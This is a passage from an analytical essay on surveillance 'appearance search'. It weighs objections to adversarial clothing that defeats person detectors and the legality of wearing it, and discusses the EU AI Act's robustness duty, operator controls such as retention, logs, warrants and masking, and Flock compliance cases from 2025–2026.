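Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to help clients harden systems against resisters where human rights are at risk, and to build in logging and automatic shutdown on misuse. They take the idea from the spyware industry, where they concede that voluntary commitments have done little to stop abuse. Their paper is about face recognition and contains no experiments, but the point about the protester and the robber applies equally to person detectors.

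### Objections to evasion

Clothing that defeats appearance search also benefits offenders, and may benefit them more than people who object to surveillance on principle. A thief needs to wear it for one afternoon, whereas an objector would have to wear it every day. Appearance search is also most useful against people who cover their faces, so defeating it would remove the main way of following a masked robber. Investigators could still watch the video or use motion search, and for a serious crime they usually will. This helps less with shoplifting, where nobody will spend a day watching recordings, and with live alerts, which would come too late if they came at all.

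**Evasion makes missing people harder to find.** According to a message in a City of Bloomington file from early 2026, cameras in the Indiana city have helped to solve child abductions and murders quickly. The message doesn't distinguish between the help that came from searching and the help that came from the recordings themselves, and the file is largely about number plate readers. Young children don't choose clothes for their effect on a detector, so evasion would seldom affect a search for a child unless a parent had bought patterned clothes for the whole family. A confused elderly man would be at real risk if he had put on such clothes for other reasons. Other missing adults have left a violent home and don't want to be found.

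**Other functions may share the detector.** Avigilon's search and its alarms use the same detection mode, so a person who escapes one can escape the other. An alarm meant to detect somebody on a railway track or in a closed swimming pool could fail in the same way. Cars also detect pedestrians, so the danger extends beyond the building. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the detector lost a person wearing a pattern as the car approached. Some cars also use radar or laser sensors, which a print on a shirt shouldn't affect.

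Patterns also tend to work poorly on detectors they were not computed for. A pattern made for a shop's camera would therefore probably not fool a car's pedestrian detector, but a pattern bought on the internet would probably not fool the shop's camera either. A garment that fools more detectors is more useful for evading the search but also more dangerous to wear on the road.

**Only some people can use clothing that evades detection.** Supporters call obfuscation a weapon of the weak, and a free browser extension does work equally well for anyone who installs it. But a garment has to suit a detector whose manufacturer keeps its design secret, which favours people with technical help. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several such tools compete, the people with the most knowledge and resources will have the most effective ones. An appearance search can follow a homeless man with one coat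 all week, and he is among the least likely to own a second coat with a computed pattern. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer for person detection.

One argument against making the search fail is that its makers will respond. Albert and colleagues imagine protesters wearing masks and the state improving its face recognition to cope with them. The protesters then switch to adversarial clothing and later to printed glasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by iris or gait. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), which shares several authors with *POTs*, cites research showing that protecting systems against "gaming" by their users can reinforce inequality.

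Makers of appearance search had commercial reasons to use facial characteristics anyway. Avigilon's owner was already advertising them as a way to recognise people after a change of clothes. A few people in patterned shirts would hardly affect such decisions, although a popular garment might. Hardening detectors against strange prints can also do some good, because they should then miss fewer people in ordinary bold clothes.

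The objections are stronger against promoting evasion as a general remedy than against individuals using it. A protester has a strong case for evasion if the police search for demonstrators and there is no court to complain to. The case is much weaker for a shopper whose only complaint is that footage of them stays searchable for a day, particularly if the garment they wear to evade the search could also keep a car from detecting them.

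### Whether evasion is legal

Laws on masks and disguises mostly concern faces and identity, and were not written with person detectors in mind. A 2010 French law bans covering the face in public places, with exceptions, and since 2019 France has imposed heavier penalties for hiding the face without good reason at a demonstration where there is disorder or a risk of it. A shirt patterned to defeat a person detector leaves the face visible, so neither rule seems to apply to it.

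Rules that refer to identity are broader. Germany's federal law on assemblies forbids demonstrators from wearing a get-up that is suited to preventing identification and intended to do so. In areas of England and Wales where a senior officer has authorised it, police can make people remove items worn wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. The wearer of a pattern could argue that any police officer can see who they are, and a prosecutor could reply that the purpose was to prevent identification from recordings. The wearer's argument seems stronger, but courts have had little occasion to consider it.

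Other laws apply only to people who commit an offence. California's penal code, for example, forbids wearing a mask or "any personal disguise" to escape recognition while committing one. A shoplifter wearing a shirt with a computed pattern might therefore face a further charge.

A prosecutor might also try laws against interfering with computers, such as the British Computer Misuse Act, which covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation. But wearing a shirt designed to defeat person detection is very different from the hacking that the Act was meant to stop, and the wearer sends the computer no command. Covering a lens with paint would be much easier to prosecute, because it damages somebody else's property.

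On private premises the owner's rules matter more. A shopping centre can usually restrict clothing as a condition of entry, as Bluewater in Kent did in 2005 when it banned hooded tops. A visitor who refuses to leave becomes a trespasser, which in England is generally a civil matter and in many American states can be a crime. Discrimination law limits such rules where they affect religious dress or disability. To enforce a ban, the owner also has to notice the garment, although the patterns that best defeat person detection tend to be conspicuous.

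#### The duty to make systems robust

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to protect them against outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits adversarial patterns well. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest amendments in the Act's text.

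The duty doesn't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, as the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the duty's start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* for the systems listed in Annex III, the part of the Act that includes biometric identification.

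Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't make it illegal to wear a pattern that defeats person detection. It applies to appearance search only if the product counts as high-risk, which depends largely on whether it performs biometric identification. A maker whose product matches only coats and trousers may have no duty to make it resist such patterns, while one whose product also uses faces and gait probably will. The law therefore requires makers to harden the products that reveal most about people.

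Article 15 has no exception for protest, so it conflicts with the advice of Albert and colleagues that vendors should refuse to harden systems against protesters. A vendor who agreed with them would have to choose its customers carefully instead. The article also benefits the public by requiring makers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If the figures covered detection as well as matching, buyers could finally compare how many people different products miss.

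### Collective measures

Rules for the operator protect even people who have never heard of adversarial patterns. They also leave person detection working for alarms, provided that the people who write the rules know which part of the system to stop.

| Measure | What it prevents | What still works | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No index of people | All appearance searches on the site | Alarms, motion search, watching | Inspect settings and stored data |
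| Short retention | Following somebody for weeks | Searching for a child lost today | Search for an older known sighting |
| Search logs | Nothing directly | Every search | Have an outsider read them |
| Warrants | Police searches without approval | Approved searches, private guards | Compare logs with court orders |
| Masking at the camera | Viewing and searching what is masked | Everything else | Look at the recording |

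#### Switching off the right part

An administrator can remove the search button from most users' screens, but the software keeps building the index, so anyone who restores the button can search past footage as well as new footage. A stronger measure is to stop computing feature vectors, so that there is no index to search. Turning off person detection goes further still, but it would also disable alarms and people counting.

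For most sites, stopping the system from producing appearance vectors is the best of these choices because it removes the search and leaves the safety functions alone. Its weakness is that someone could later build the missing index by running new software over the stored video.

A contract should name the search for people explicitly. Chemello (2026), in *Surprise, Surprise*, warned drivers that Flock's FreeForm looks for people as well as vehicles. A town that thinks of its supplier as a plate reader company could easily overlook this. Berkeley's planned purchases in March 2026 included 16 fixed video cameras and feeds from private cameras, and FreeForm searches both kinds of source for people.

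The Berkeley board's letter shows how a contract's general terms can undermine a specific promise. The agreement the city was considering let Flock make any platform upgrade it thought necessary to stay competitive, without the customer's consent. The city could leave only if it proved a material breach and Flock then failed to fix it within 30 days. The agreement capped Flock's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme. The board asked for written consent before any change to access or search functions, a right to leave on reasonable notice, and financial penalties if Flock switched on a feature without permission.

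It also objected to Flock's permanent licence to use "anonymized" data to develop products. For appearance search, much would depend on what counts as anonymized, because a feature vector has no name attached but is made to find the same person again.

#### Retention

How long a system keeps its index determines which searches are possible. The commuter in the earlier example, who passes two cameras a day in the same coat, leaves 60 sightings in a month, six in 72 hours and two in one day. A search for a lost child rarely needs more than a few hours of records. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, operators need stronger reasons the longer they keep recordings, especially beyond 72 hours. New Hampshire generally requires police to delete a plate reader scan within three minutes unless it produces a match.

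An operator could also keep the index for one day and the video for a month. Detectives investigating a murder could still watch the recordings or analyse them again. Running new software over a month of video from 100 cameras would take about three months on one graphics card, so nobody would do it to find a man who had lingered at a stop sign. The delay would be a safeguard, but it would weaken every year as computers became cheaper or faster.

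#### Logs and warrants

Logs have revealed a good deal in 2026, including the loitering searches reported in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026). But they help only after a search has been made, and only if somebody reads them. The Berkeley board recommends auditing the access logs at least once a month.

Random audits are better at catching widespread abuse than rare abuse. Suppose a town's log contains 50,000 searches a month and an auditor reads a random 300. If one search in a hundred is improper, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one improper search. If the only improper searches are five by one officer looking for a former partner, the chance is about 3 percent. To catch that officer, the auditor needs to look for patterns, such as one user repeatedly searching for the same description without a case number.

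A warrant requirement suits a tool that can reconstruct a person's week because it takes effect before the search. It needs an exception for emergencies, such as a missing six-year-old, and searches made under that exception need a later review to stop it from becoming the rule. The requirement does not cover guards in a shopping centre. It can also fail in practice, as it probably did when French police neglected the rule on magistrates' approval. A system that refuses to search without a court reference would help only if someone compared the references with the court's records, because an officer could type in any number.

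#### Masking at the camera

A camera can black out a fixed part of its picture, such as a neighbour's window, before it sends or stores anything. This needs no detector, and anyone who sees the recording can confirm that the area is blacked out. This method doesn't help in a corridor that the operator wants to watch.

Other masking software blurs people wherever they appear. If it relies on person detection, anyone the detector misses appears unblurred in the masked video, even though the same miss keeps them out of a search index. An adversarial pattern could therefore expose its wearer at a site that was trying to protect visitors. Masking everything that moves avoids this problem but hides much of what the camera is there to record.

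### Whether anyone could verify compliance

The clearest cases from 2025 and 2026 concern Flock's plate readers, not searches for people by appearance. They are still relevant because customers control both through the supplier's software. The Berkeley board's letter describes four of these cases.

| Place | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California | Settings had opened the city's data to outside agencies | The city's police, after more than a year |
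| Eugene, Oregon | Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered shut down | A member of the community |
| Berkeley, California | Outside agencies had searched city data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" | The city police's own audit |
| Illinois | Flock had given federal border officers access to plate data | An audit by the Secretary of State |

In Mountain View, a nationwide setting had let federal agencies search the city's data, against state law and the department's policy. A statewide setting had been active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras since their installation and allowed about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 Californian agencies. The police chief shut down all the cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later. According to the board, nobody had been reading the access logs. Reading a few entries might have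 revealed the problem, since every search by an outside agency was evidence that a setting was wrong.

Eugene's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on being able to switch the system off, because the police gave a clear order and the supplier's system did not follow it. In Charlottesville, Virginia, the city manager ordered the cameras off in December 2025 after concerns that they had been operating during a pause. A town can be sure a camera isn't filming people if it cuts the power or covers the lens, but it has no equally simple way to tell whether the software has stopped indexing them, because the camera looks the same either way.

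The board counts at least 42 places that have ended or paused Flock contracts. Ending one can be slow. Prosser, in Washington State, switched off its cameras in January 2026, but its contract ran until November. Public access to records helps outsiders check on the police, but it can also lead to a shutdown. Skamania County, also in Washington, turned its cameras off in 2025 because of a public records ruling, since images available to journalists may also be available to stalkers.

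Dunwoody, the Georgia city where Flock staff had viewed a camera at a Jewish community centre, negotiated with the company before signing a contract. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the council twice deferred a one-year, $15,000 contract for emergency dispatch software, then approved it unanimously. The campaign site Ban the Cams, in *Dunwoody City Council approves twice-delayed Flock contract* (2026), says that the city barred Flock from training models on its data and required alerts about security breaches. The city can enforce these terms only if it learns of a violation, but it can't see what Flock trains its models on and relies on Flock to report breaches.

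Flock introduced new auditing and accountability controls on 13 August 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). The controls may well make misuse easier to find, but Flock designs and runs them. Six weeks later, after testimony in the Senate, *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* (Kimery, 2026) still described open questions about oversight and data sharing.

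In France, removing BriefCam ended the gendarmerie's use of it but left the CNIL's inspectors unable to examine its appearance search. An authority that orders a system's removal should first secure its settings, logs and software version, and keep them where neither the police nor the supplier can change them.
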